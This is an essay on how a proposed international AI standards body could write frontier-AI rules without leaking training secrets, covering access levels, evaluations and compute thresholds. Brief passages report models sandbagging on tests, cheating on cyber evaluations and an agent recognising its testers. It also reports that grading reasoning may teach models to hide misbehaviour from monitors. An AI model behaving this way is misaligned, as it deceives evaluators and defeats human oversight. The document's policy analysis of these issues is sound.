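# How an International AI Standards Body Could Keep Its Rules Current Without Spreading Dangerous Knowledge

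## The problem and where it comes from

An international AI standards body would write safety rules that many countries could adopt. The most capable AI systems change within months, so the body would have to revise its rules often, and to revise them well its staff would probably need to know how the leading companies train their newest systems. The same knowledge would help a hostile state or a criminal group build a dangerous system, and an organisation that keeps collecting it may also spread it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes this difficulty in about three pages of a longer proposal for a new organisation, the International AI Organization (IAIO). No such organisation exists yet, but any body that writes rules for the most advanced models on behalf of competing states would face some version of the difficulty.

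### Standards, laws and evaluations

A standard is an agreed document that describes how people should build, test or manage something. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), formally define a standard as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (ISO, *Consumers and Standards*). Some standards are a page of vocabulary, while others are very detailed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) cites the US standard for children's car booster seats, which runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the crash dummies' clothes.

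Unlike a law, which binds everyone in its territory, a standard binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it. Malaysia's electrical regulations, for instance, make standards compulsory for 31 categories of household appliances, and the booster-seat standard is compulsory in the United States because it is part of federal law. Under some laws, following a standard is one accepted way to comply, but not the only one.

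An AI evaluation tests what a particular model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will give a user instructions for a terrorist attack. A standard can require that evaluation, describe how to run it and define what counts as a pass, so that testers in two countries reach the same answer about the same model. A standards body needs expertise to choose the tests and set the pass marks.

ISO counts the spread of expertise among the benefits of its standards, which "codify the latest technology and facilitate its transfer" and so make expert knowledge available to all. That seems unobjectionable for food hygiene or toy safety, but it becomes a concern when the knowledge includes methods for training dangerous AI models.

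### Who writes AI standards today

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and IEC created in 2017. The American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat. The committee's programme covers basic AI concepts, data, trustworthiness and applications (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Its documents are shared fairly widely, since ISO lists dozens of other committees that can read them, including the ones for cinematography and for lifts and escalators.

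In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, the regional counterparts of ISO and IEC, write standards to support the European Union's AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the Commission has checked such a standard against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The drafting has run late, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish the key documents by the end of 2026. One of them, a standard on quality management, was adopted in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, lists 14 October 2026 as its effective date.

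National AI institutes are government bodies that test frontier AI and advise on its safety. They mostly develop testing practices that formal standards bodies can later draw on. For example, the American institute, CAISI, has published draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations (NIST, 2026). Ten institutes or governments, not including China, belong to an international network on the science of evaluation that dates from 2024. The British institute, UK AISI (2026), lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

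None of this work, such as the standards for vocabulary and quality management, clearly requires knowing how a leading company trains its models. The industry experts on the committees can contribute general know-how without revealing what their employers most want to protect. The problem arises when a standards body has to decide which frontier models are dangerous.

### Frontier AI, training methods and proliferation

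Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Trager and colleagues define a frontier model by its danger instead, as a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, with capabilities sufficient to pose significant risks to public safety. Both definitions will usually cover a leading model when it is released. Once newer models overtake it, a dangerous model no longer counts as frontier under the first definition, but it still does under the second because it keeps the capabilities that made it dangerous.

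Training methods are the algorithms, data preparation and settings that a developer uses to make a model. The settings, or hyperparameters, include the size of the model and how strongly each batch of examples changes it. Frontier knowledge is knowledge of training methods that only the leading developers have. A rival who learns these methods can train new models, given enough chips, and keep improving them, whereas a spy who copies a finished model gets only that model. Trager and colleagues point out that computing hardware is "rivalrous", meaning that if one actor has a chip, another does not. Many developers can use the same method at once, and nobody can take it back from a competitor who has understood it.

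Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities, or of the knowledge needed to build them, to actors who lacked them. Most technology that spreads is not dangerous in this way, and people who worry about proliferation generally want harmless technology to spread further. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO, or a separate organisation, share safe AI technology and widen access to its benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a survey of bodies that states might set up, goes further and outlines a Frontier AI Collaborative whose main purpose would be to bring advanced AI to countries that lack it.

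Whether a transfer counts as proliferation depends on what the recipient can do with it. A hospital that gains access to a diagnostic model gains a service, but a government that learns how to train general-purpose models at a tenth of the usual cost can use the same method to help its hospitals or its weapons laboratories. There may therefore be no clean way to share the beneficial uses of general-purpose AI without the dangerous ones. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023) describes this as a "difficult tension" between sharing the benefits of AI and preventing dangerous systems from proliferating.

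### How the International AI Organization would work

The proposal covers only civilian AI, not systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of such schemes, records an earlier proposal of the same name by Erdélyi and Goldsmith. Their "International AI Organisation" would be a much weaker body, a forum for discussion and non-binding rules.

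In Trager and colleagues' version, the IAIO would first write minimum standards together with national regulators and firms. Many of these standards would specify what national rules must contain. The proposal sketches a three-part licensing system that each state would have to run. Developers would need a licence to create and release any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure training computation). Firms that train models on a large scale would themselves need a licence, as would data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips. Before training a large model, a firm would have to tell its national regulator about the training procedure, the data and the hardware.

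Next, states would put the standards into national law, and IAIO auditors would check whether each country has adopted the rules and can reliably enforce them. The IAIO would certify countries that pass, but it would not certify firms. Trager and colleagues borrow this from civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits each country's oversight system. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the UN agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

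The scheme would be enforced through trade restrictions. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and they could also stop selling those states advanced chips. In the stronger variant, a state must write these restrictions into its own law before it can obtain a certificate. Governments normally have to find the will to act together before they can punish an offender, but under this variant punishment is the default and they would have to act together to prevent it. The drawbacks are that the founding members need more political will at the start, and that if one of the big markets left, the others might follow.

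Countries too small or too poor to run their own regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect firms for them. The leading AI states would presumably inspect their own companies, so the secrets that inspectors see would stay with national regulators. This is a large part of the reason for certifying states. Trager and colleagues think that if an international body inspected the most advanced firms itself, proliferation through the inspections "would be likely".

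They have reason to worry about the IAIO's member states. On their account, the great powers agree on the basic aims of nuclear and aviation oversight; no nuclear-armed state, for example, wants more countries to have the bomb. But these powers have diverging interests in AI, and some governments might see the IAIO's monitoring as a chance to learn what the best firms in rival states can do.

### The argument in four premises

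Keeping international inspectors out of the leading firms still leaves the writing of the standards. Trager and colleagues take this up in a section with the title "Mitigating Proliferation Dangers from Governance Processes". They do not number the steps of their reasoning, and the last step is mostly implicit, but it comes to this:

1. Useful standards for frontier AI need frontier knowledge.
2. Because the technology changes fast, the need recurs.
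3. A body that holds the knowledge can leak it.
4. The leak would do harm that would not have happened anyway.

Trager and colleagues claim only that the IAIO could set standards "most effectively" if it had full knowledge of the science behind model development, which would probably include the leading algorithms. A body without that knowledge could still write standards, but they would be worse, to a degree that varies from one standard to the next.

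If the IAIO needed a secret only once, a developer could brief one trusted official. But it needs the current state of the art at every revision, so someone has to maintain its access for years as new staff join and new material arrives, and each revision is another chance for something to go wrong.

According to Trager and colleagues, leaks can happen in two main ways. Staff may learn technical secrets through their duties, by accident or by snooping, or an intruder may copy the organisation's stored information, either on the premises or through a cyber-attack. They add that the published standard itself may contain some of the knowledge that went into it.

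The last premise, and the easiest to overlook, is that methods spread without any help from a standards body, as researchers publish and change jobs and rivals work them out independently. Trager and colleagues touch on this in a footnote about a hypothetical algorithmic advance that makes computing ten times more efficient. Telling an international regulator about the advance might expose it to competitors and hostile governments. But telling the regulator may also matter less before the idea begins to spread, because until then the developer's home government can oversee its use.

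Ho and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a leak of the imaginary advance would give its recipient roughly two years of the field's ordinary progress if nobody else was close to finding it, but almost nothing if the method was already circulating.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. A standard that drafters can write from public knowledge poses no problem, even if the body leaks information, and a secret that will be public next month is hardly worth keeping from the body. The argument may therefore hold for some standards and fail for others.

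### Two problems in one institution

The survey by Ho and colleagues came out slightly earlier in 2023 than the IAIO proposal and shares three authors with it (Trager, Lewis Ho and Allison Carnegie). It considers four possible institutions and covers both parts of the problem, but under different institutions. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, but might struggle to keep up with frontier AI because international standard-setting tends to be slow. Ho and colleagues suggest that it might work with faster-moving expert bodies, or leave urgent risks at first to a smaller group of states. They associate the danger of spreading dual-use technology, meaning technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, with the Frontier AI Collaborative. This makes sense because an organisation that exists to distribute advanced AI has to consider who receives it.

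In discussing the Governance Organization, the paper says that states might fear international inspections would expose their secrets to adversaries. It raises no similar worry about the people who draft the rules.

Trager and colleagues place both slow drafting and leaked secrets within the standards body, which I think is what their short section adds. A government can work on these problems separately if they occur in different organisations, but in a single organisation the remedies interfere with each other. The body could draft faster by briefing its staff more often and bringing in more outside experts, but protecting secrets would mean admitting fewer people and clearing every document before it circulates, which takes time.

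### How serious Trager and colleagues think it is

They call the concern "significant" but say it "should not be overstated", partly because the argument doesn't apply to many standards. They think tests for algorithmic bias largely need no frontier knowledge. The same may be true of some tests for threats to public safety, such as whether a model will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack or try to coerce its users. They think an IAIO that set only standards like these would probably still improve public welfare.

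They are less hopeful about the remaining standards. They discuss several remedies, including confidentiality rules like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to protect intelligence its member states provide, and expect these to help without fully solving the problem. They also expect that governments at the frontier will sometimes refuse to share what they know, even where the public would benefit, leaks aside. The more likely failure may then be that the IAIO never receives the secrets it could leak, and writes its standard without the facts it needs.

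The verdict seems reasonable, but it rests on a handful of examples. Trager and colleagues don't estimate how many standards are harmless, or say whether the harmless ones matter most for preventing a catastrophe. One of their examples also gives some evidence against the verdict. They cite the Alignment Research Center's evaluations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic to show that a safety test may need little proprietary knowledge, but they add that the Center, a non-profit, "does have deep technical expertise".

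## What the authors of a standard need to know

Whether people need frontier knowledge to write a useful standard for frontier AI depends on what the standard is about. They can write a glossary from the scientific literature, but to write a rule on how to train a model safely, they may have to know how the leading companies train theirs. The British government's AI testers now want agreed practices for the development stage, where rules are more likely to need such knowledge.

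### Five depths of knowledge

A person outside the company can know a frontier model at roughly five depths, from the most public to the most secret:

1. Published science: papers, textbooks and open-weight models, which anyone can download and take apart.
2. Summary figures: the model's scores on known tests and the total computation its training used.
3. Query access: the chance to send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer does, though a tester may get a version without the usual safety filters.
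4. Internal access: the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the signals that pass through the model as it works.
5. Training methods: the developer's recipe for the model, including its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it practised.

Leaks generally get worse further down the list. Competitors learn little from a test score, which they can often read in the company's own announcement. Leaked weights are worse, because running a model takes far less computation than training it. Trager and colleagues point out that many more groups could run an advanced model, if they obtained it, than could create one. Leaked training methods are worse still, because they stay useful after any one model is out of date.

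Knowledge of training methods also ranges from general to detailed. Everyone in the field knows that companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Companies keep secret the tasks, graders and settings that work best. Someone who knows that companies train models this way, and how it tends to go wrong, may be able to write a sensible rule about it without seeing those details.

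### Testing one model and writing a rule for all of them

Most research on access concerns auditors, who test a particular model for a regulator or the public. In 2023 Trager and colleagues wrote that different evaluations would need different kinds of access, from inputs and outputs up to model internals and training environments. They cited a working paper on the access outside researchers need. Bucknall and Trager published it later that year as *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*.

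*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on queries alone. An auditor who can only send queries may miss failures that those queries don't trigger. An auditor with the weights can search for harmful behaviour more systematically, look for signs of it inside the model, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a hidden ability comes out. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to materials such as code, data, documentation and the developer's own test results, because an auditor who knows how a model was developed can choose better tests.

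Later work has mostly supported the same view. Apollo Research's *Global Policy* page lists a 2026 memorandum on the need for deeper, "white-box" access to a model's internals in evaluations for loss of control. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. An auditor who sees only the model's answers may find it hard to tell sandbagging from a real lack of ability.

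The access described above is for testing one model, and the people who write a standard mostly don't need it. Anyone who has read Casper and colleagues can write a rule that auditors must be able to fine-tune the model, even without ever having had access to a frontier model's weights. The IAIO's drafters could therefore leave access to the weights to national inspectors.

Still, people learn what to test for largely by testing. A standards body whose staff had never had deep access to any model would have to rely on the word of people who had. In a drafting meeting, those people would mostly contribute judgement about which tests give misleading results and which dangers testers overlook. Leaking that judgement would usually do less harm than leaking weights or training methods.

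### What each kind of standard requires

Standards for terminology need only published science. ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, defines AI concepts, including bias and fairness. An update will add terms for advanced AI, according to Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*

Management standards require a company to organise itself in a certain way, for instance by assigning responsibility for risks and keeping records of how it handled them. Roberts and Ziosi name ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the few international AI standards that companies, including Anthropic, have begun to use. People who write such a standard need to know how companies manage risk, and the same procedures apply however a model is trained.

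Standards for evaluation methods vary more in how much frontier knowledge they require. Trager and colleagues give testing for algorithmic bias as one example that requires little. ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers sources of bias, statistical measures of it and ways to treat it. A tester can apply many such measures with query access alone, for instance by submitting the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and comparing the answers.

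Roberts and Ziosi question whether that document fits large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It doesn't deal with them specifically, and many fairness standards assume a system that sorts people into categories, whereas a language model writes text. But filling this gap takes research and agreement, neither of which requires a company's secrets. One of their interviewees said that a standard based on the American four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in Britain. Under that rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination, so if half of the male applicants get an interview, a rate below 40% for women would raise a concern. Knowing how a model was made would not settle which country's law the standard should follow.

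Trager and colleagues' other example, a test of whether a model will give instructions for a terrorist attack, also needs little beyond query access. The tester asks for instructions in as many ways as possible, and an expert reads the answers. The expert's knowledge of attacks and weapons is dangerous, but it doesn't help anyone train a model. National institutes have begun to agree on how to run evaluations in general. Their international network completed its first guidance document on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

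A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stricter rules begin. Some rules use training computation as a stand-in because a regulator can count it. Developers already have capability thresholds in their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes commitments to stop deploying a model, or even stop developing it, if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready. To turn such a commitment into a standard, the standard's authors have to decide which abilities are dangerous enough, with help from experts on weapons or hacking. They also have to decide what test result shows that a model has the ability, which requires current models' scores and probably query access to those models.

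METR's list also includes commitments on when to test, for example during training as well as before deployment. Here the people writing a standard begin to need deeper technical knowledge, because a monthly test may come too late if a model's abilities can rise sharply within a few weeks of further training. Those who run the training know best how quickly this happens.

Writing a security standard requires relatively little sensitive knowledge. The *Issue Brief* on security from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, treats conventional software security practices, including written policies and physical protection, as a foundation. Developers then have to add measures for the particular risks of frontier AI. People writing a security standard have to know what is worth stealing and roughly where companies keep it. They can require a company to limit how many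 employees see its training settings without learning the settings themselves.

### Required safeguards during training

The case for frontier knowledge is strongest for rules about how developers train a model. OpenAI proposed guidelines for its own reinforcement learning in September 2026, after a series of security incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves). According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training (training a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring.

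One recommendation is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Developers read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write such reasoning without changing its behaviour. Before making this a standard, someone would have to judge how serious the risk is, what a developer gives up by complying, and whether the rule makes sense for a company that trains its models differently. The answers could all change with the next change in training methods.

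The recommendations on containment and monitoring take less knowledge to turn into rules. OpenAI wants developers to keep attacking their own sandboxes, the sealed-off computer systems in which models train, and to store records of what agents do that nobody can alter. A security engineer who has never trained a large model could write most of a standard on either point. Writing a rule that applies during training can therefore require little knowledge of how the model learns.

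Britain's AI Security Institute is also turning its attention to this stage. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) presents the practices and controls it considers most urgent. The institute's staff write that rapid progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the document as technical guidance on gaps in both training and evaluation. The institute hopes to work out best practice with developers rather than impose requirements, and this work could later inform formal standards.

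Proposals from 2023 had a different emphasis. *Frontier AI regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, suggested an initial set of four safety standards. Developers would assess risks before deployment, let outsiders examine the model's behaviour, use the risk assessments in deployment decisions, and monitor for new information afterwards. None of the four covers how to train a model. If attention keeps shifting from releasing models to training them, a larger share of the useful standards will require frontier knowledge than Trager and colleagues' examples suggest.

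Some of that knowledge may be available without anyone revealing secrets. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on filtering dangerous material out of training data, a safeguard that developers use. Its researchers studied open-weight protein models, which are AI systems for biology, and found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone later fine-tunes the model. Standards writers could use that result now, but they would still have to ask the leading developers whether it holds for their largest general-purpose models.

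### Evidence from fifty interviews

Roberts and Ziosi's 2025 study gives a fuller picture of what formal standards bodies can manage. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and sought out people with different stakes. Some wrote standards at the formal bodies, some worked for competing institutions such as business consortia, and others had to use the standards in government or industry. They included outsiders because standards-makers have an interest in their own institution writing more standards. One interviewee complained that some of them treat every problem as a job for ISO.

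The questions covered the current standards, how well they apply to advanced AI, and whether formal bodies or other institutions should fill the gaps. Roberts and Ziosi focused on fairness in large language models. Their interviewees thought the formal bodies had good reputations and could play some part, but described four difficulties. Few companies adopt the standards. Committees used to technical questions struggle with questions of value. Civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries take little part. The procedures are also too slow for the technology, and wider participation sometimes slows them further because newcomers reopen questions on which a committee had nearly agreed.

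Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should keep to well-established, or "trailing-edge", issues and partner with faster institutions on "leading-edge" ones. A standard would set out the general process, and a national AI institute or a business consortium would write the detailed technical specification. For example, a standard might require a developer to evaluate its model for safety, and the developer could use benchmarks from MLCommons, an engineering consortium.

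This division of labour would spare bodies like ISO most of the need for frontier knowledge, and most of the risk of leaking it. Whoever writes the specifications would need that knowledge instead. An IAIO would have to either write its own specifications or adopt those of national institutes and companies, whose reasoning it might be unable to check. Such cooperation is also not far along. Roberts and Ziosi found that relationships between the formal bodies and the national institutes "appear weak".

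Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness, which limits what one can conclude about dangerous capabilities. They say fairness is not meant to represent every issue in advanced AI, and Trager and colleagues expect it to be one of the areas where frontier knowledge matters least. The interviews are good evidence that formal procedures are slow and that some questions are too political for a technical committee, but much weaker evidence about whether a committee with access to companies' secrets would write better rules on, say, AI-assisted hacking.

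### Prescribing results and leaving the methods to developers

A standards body could avoid most questions about training by prescribing results rather than methods. For instance, a standard might require that a team of experts with two weeks of unrestricted queries fail to get usable attack instructions out of a model. The developer could meet this requirement by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, or screening its answers, and the body would not need to know which. If the standard instead required developers to filter the data, the body would have to know whether filtering works, and check again whenever training methods change.

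This is a serious objection to the premise that useful standards need frontier knowledge, and some existing rules leave even more to the developer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, discusses laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, all of which require developers to make and carry out plans for managing the risks of using their models internally. Because the developer writes the plan, the rule-makers need to know very little about how the company trains its models.

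But someone still has to judge whether a test measures the danger, and UK AISI's recent work suggests this is hard. Its researchers found cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations, so a model's score may not reflect the skill the test was supposed to measure. They also showed that an AI agent's measured ability changes when it is allowed more computation than usual during a test, so a model could pass a safety test under one limit and fail it under another. In April 2026 they reported that an agent in one of their sandboxes had identified the institute by name, despite their initial countermeasures. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it.

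None of these discoveries obviously depended on knowing a company's training methods, which supports the objection. But interpreting a result can require some knowledge of training. When a model does well on a safety test, the tester will want to know whether its training included similar tests, because a model that has practised on the questions may pass without being safe. The developer can answer that without disclosing its full training method. So the people writing a results-based standard need reliable answers to particular questions about training, either from the developer or from a national regulator that has checked. This is much less than the full knowledge of the science behind model development that Trager and colleagues think would be most effective.

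Results-based standards also have gaps that better tests won't close. A standard can only prescribe results its writers have thought of, and Trager and colleagues note that the capabilities of frontier models are potentially unpredictable. A test at release also doesn't prevent harm that happens earlier. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release; Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A standard could require tests during training instead, but its writers would then have to know when in training a test is informative.

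### Dependence on a few companies

Depending on the leading companies may be a greater risk for a standards body than leaking their secrets. Trager and colleagues write that a small number of private organisations hold most of the technical expertise needed for standards, and that any new body will have to draw on it in a structured way. They point to the civil aviation agency, whose technical panels use experts from industry. A body that borrows experts holds fewer secrets itself, but those experts decide what to tell it, and their employers will have to follow the resulting rules.

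Industry already supplies much of the material. The 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues lists 24 authors, eight of whom gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm. A Frontier Model Forum technical report on how developers assess dangerous capabilities draws its examples mainly from the practices of the Forum's own members. This need not be sinister, since these are the people who have done the work, and the 2023 paper discussed giving regulators enforcement powers and requiring licences. Still, an outsider who suspected that a recommendation unduly favoured the companies would find it hard to prove.

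In formal standards committees, the imbalance is partly due to some participants having much more time than others. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that big technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. ISO and IEC give each country one vote, but a company with offices in many countries can place experts on several national committees.

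The companies with this influence don't always have the most relevant knowledge. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the formal process. Unlike telephone networks and the internet, a chatbot can work without shared technical standards, so these companies have less reason to learn the procedures. They take part in faster-moving groups instead. A formal committee may therefore be open to pressure from large technology companies and still lack the frontier knowledge it needs.

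Voting rules can limit the pressure. Trager and colleagues describe the Forest Stewardship Council, which runs a certification scheme for timber and divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. Equal votes help less when a dispute depends on a technical fact that only one side can check.

The other remedy is for the body to employ its own experts. American planners argued in 1946 that an atomic energy agency would have to do its own research for much the same reason. Britain's experience suggests that a public institution can do this for AI, up to a point. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the AI Security Institute with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, and with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models reached the market. But GovInsider's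 *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that staff and investment for AI safety at public institutions grow more slowly than private research. It adds that British security clearance can prevent experts who have not lived in the country for long from sharing their technical knowledge in classified settings. An international organisation would face that problem more often, because its staff would come from many countries.

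Good staff also need models to study. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. That goodwill may depend on the American government. In September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The same month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished. A British minister has since said that the institute is testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain is a close ally of the United States, and an international body that included America's rivals would presumably find access harder to get and keep.

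## A worked example: setting a compute threshold

Trager and colleagues use a compute threshold to show why a standards body might need frontier knowledge. Such a threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model gets closer scrutiny. Because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation, whoever sets the threshold might have to know the state of the art in algorithmic efficiency. The example is easy to examine because the standard is a single number, the European Union and California already have such a number in law, and a short formula shows how fast it goes out of date.

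### Why rules count computation

Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before training starts, so a regulator can apply a compute threshold before there is a model to test for danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives this as one reason to measure computation. More computation also tends to produce a more capable model, outsiders can check the figure, and large amounts cost so much that the rule mostly affects rich companies.

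One way to calculate the figure is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time, and the share of top speed they reached in practice. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they ran at 40% of top speed, ten weeks of training would come to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The other way is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the same model. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the first method, based on hardware, partly because developers may regard the size of a model and its dataset as secrets, while the number of chips and the hours they ran reveal little about how the company trained the model.

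However, computation is "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which recommends that regulators use it to pick out models for a closer look, not to make high-stakes decisions. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which predates the Commission's study of the same main title, cites another researcher's warning that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

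### The thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, unless it can show that the model poses no systemic risk. Regulators also use a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. At least 201 models had used that much compute, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

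The law's drafters expected the higher number to change. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official online text current to July 2026, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms have improved. The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can also single out a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

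California set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations in September 2025. The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, counts computation for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier bill, *SB 1047*, would have required a state agency to update the definition each year by regulation, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

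### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Suppose a regulator finds that models trained with T FLOP are the first to reach some dangerous capability. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g every year, then after t years a developer can reach the same capability with T / gᵗ FLOP. A threshold still at T is too high by a factor of gᵗ, and the error reaches ten when

t = ln 10 / ln g

Estimates of g differ widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites 2024 research that put it at about 3, which matches the tenfold saving every two years mentioned earlier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 9 for the most efficient methods, with a range from 3 to 40. The table adds 6 and 16, which are within that range, and 60, above it, to show how much the answer depends on g.

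| Yearly growth in efficiency (g) | Where the rate comes from | Years until the threshold is wrong by a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2024 research; low end of the 2025 range | 2.1 |
| 6 | Trial value | 1.3 |
| 9 | Central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues | 1.0 |
| 16 | Trial value | 0.8 |
| 60 | Trial value, above the 2025 range | 0.6 |

A yearly rate also makes progress look smoother than it is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses experiments and calculations to account for a gain of about 3,360 times over roughly a decade, or about 2.3 times a year. An earlier estimate was 22,000 times, or about 2.7 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the smaller gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which most language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training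 data. A threshold that has been nearly right for years could therefore become badly wrong within months.

The gains also depend on scale. For very small models, all the improvements in the study combined raised efficiency only about eightfold. A regulator that tested new methods on small models to save money could miss most of their effect on large ones.

### A fixed level of danger or the current frontier

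The formula assumes that the regulator wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger. This fits the definition of a frontier model in Trager and colleagues, which is based on danger. A regulator who wants to inspect the most advanced models of the day needs a rising threshold, because developers keep using more computation. Erben and colleagues report that training computation for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If both regulators started at 10²⁵ FLOP, with g at 3 and computation growing 4.5-fold a year, then two years later the first would need a threshold of about 10²⁴ FLOP and the second about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

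Existing laws tend to define their scope by the current frontier. The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and California's reviewers must keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Erben and colleagues advise the Commission to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ and review it twice a year. They want it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because a regulator can examine only a limited number. They also consider setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. A regulator could do that from a list of training runs, without knowing anything about algorithms, so the premise that useful standards need frontier knowledge is false for this kind of threshold.

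The drawback is that the threshold stops covering last year's dangerous capability just as it becomes cheap enough for more developers to reach. Erben and colleagues would mostly leave this to other rules, since a lower threshold would also catch many older models that used a lot of computation inefficiently. But an IAIO worried about dangerous capabilities reaching new actors would probably want to hold the level of danger fixed, which requires an estimate of g.

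### Measuring efficiency without seeing the method

In a footnote to their example, Trager and colleagues concede that knowing how efficient algorithms are is different from knowing the algorithms. A regulator can estimate efficiency from how much computation went into some models and how well they did on benchmarks (standard tests). Similarly, a driver can work out a car's fuel consumption from the fuel gauge and milometer without knowing how the engine works.

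The following numbers are invented. A regulator has three models, all tested under the same conditions:

| Model | Year | Training computation | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 |
| B | 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 |
| C | 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 57 |

Between A and B, which used the methods of 2025, ten times the computation added ten points. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of computation, a score of 57 would have taken about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025. C reached that score with 10²⁵ FLOP, so the methods of 2026 are about five times as efficient. If experts consider a score of 60 dangerous, the regulator should lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator doesn't have to know whether C's developer used better data, a new design or a cleverer training schedule.

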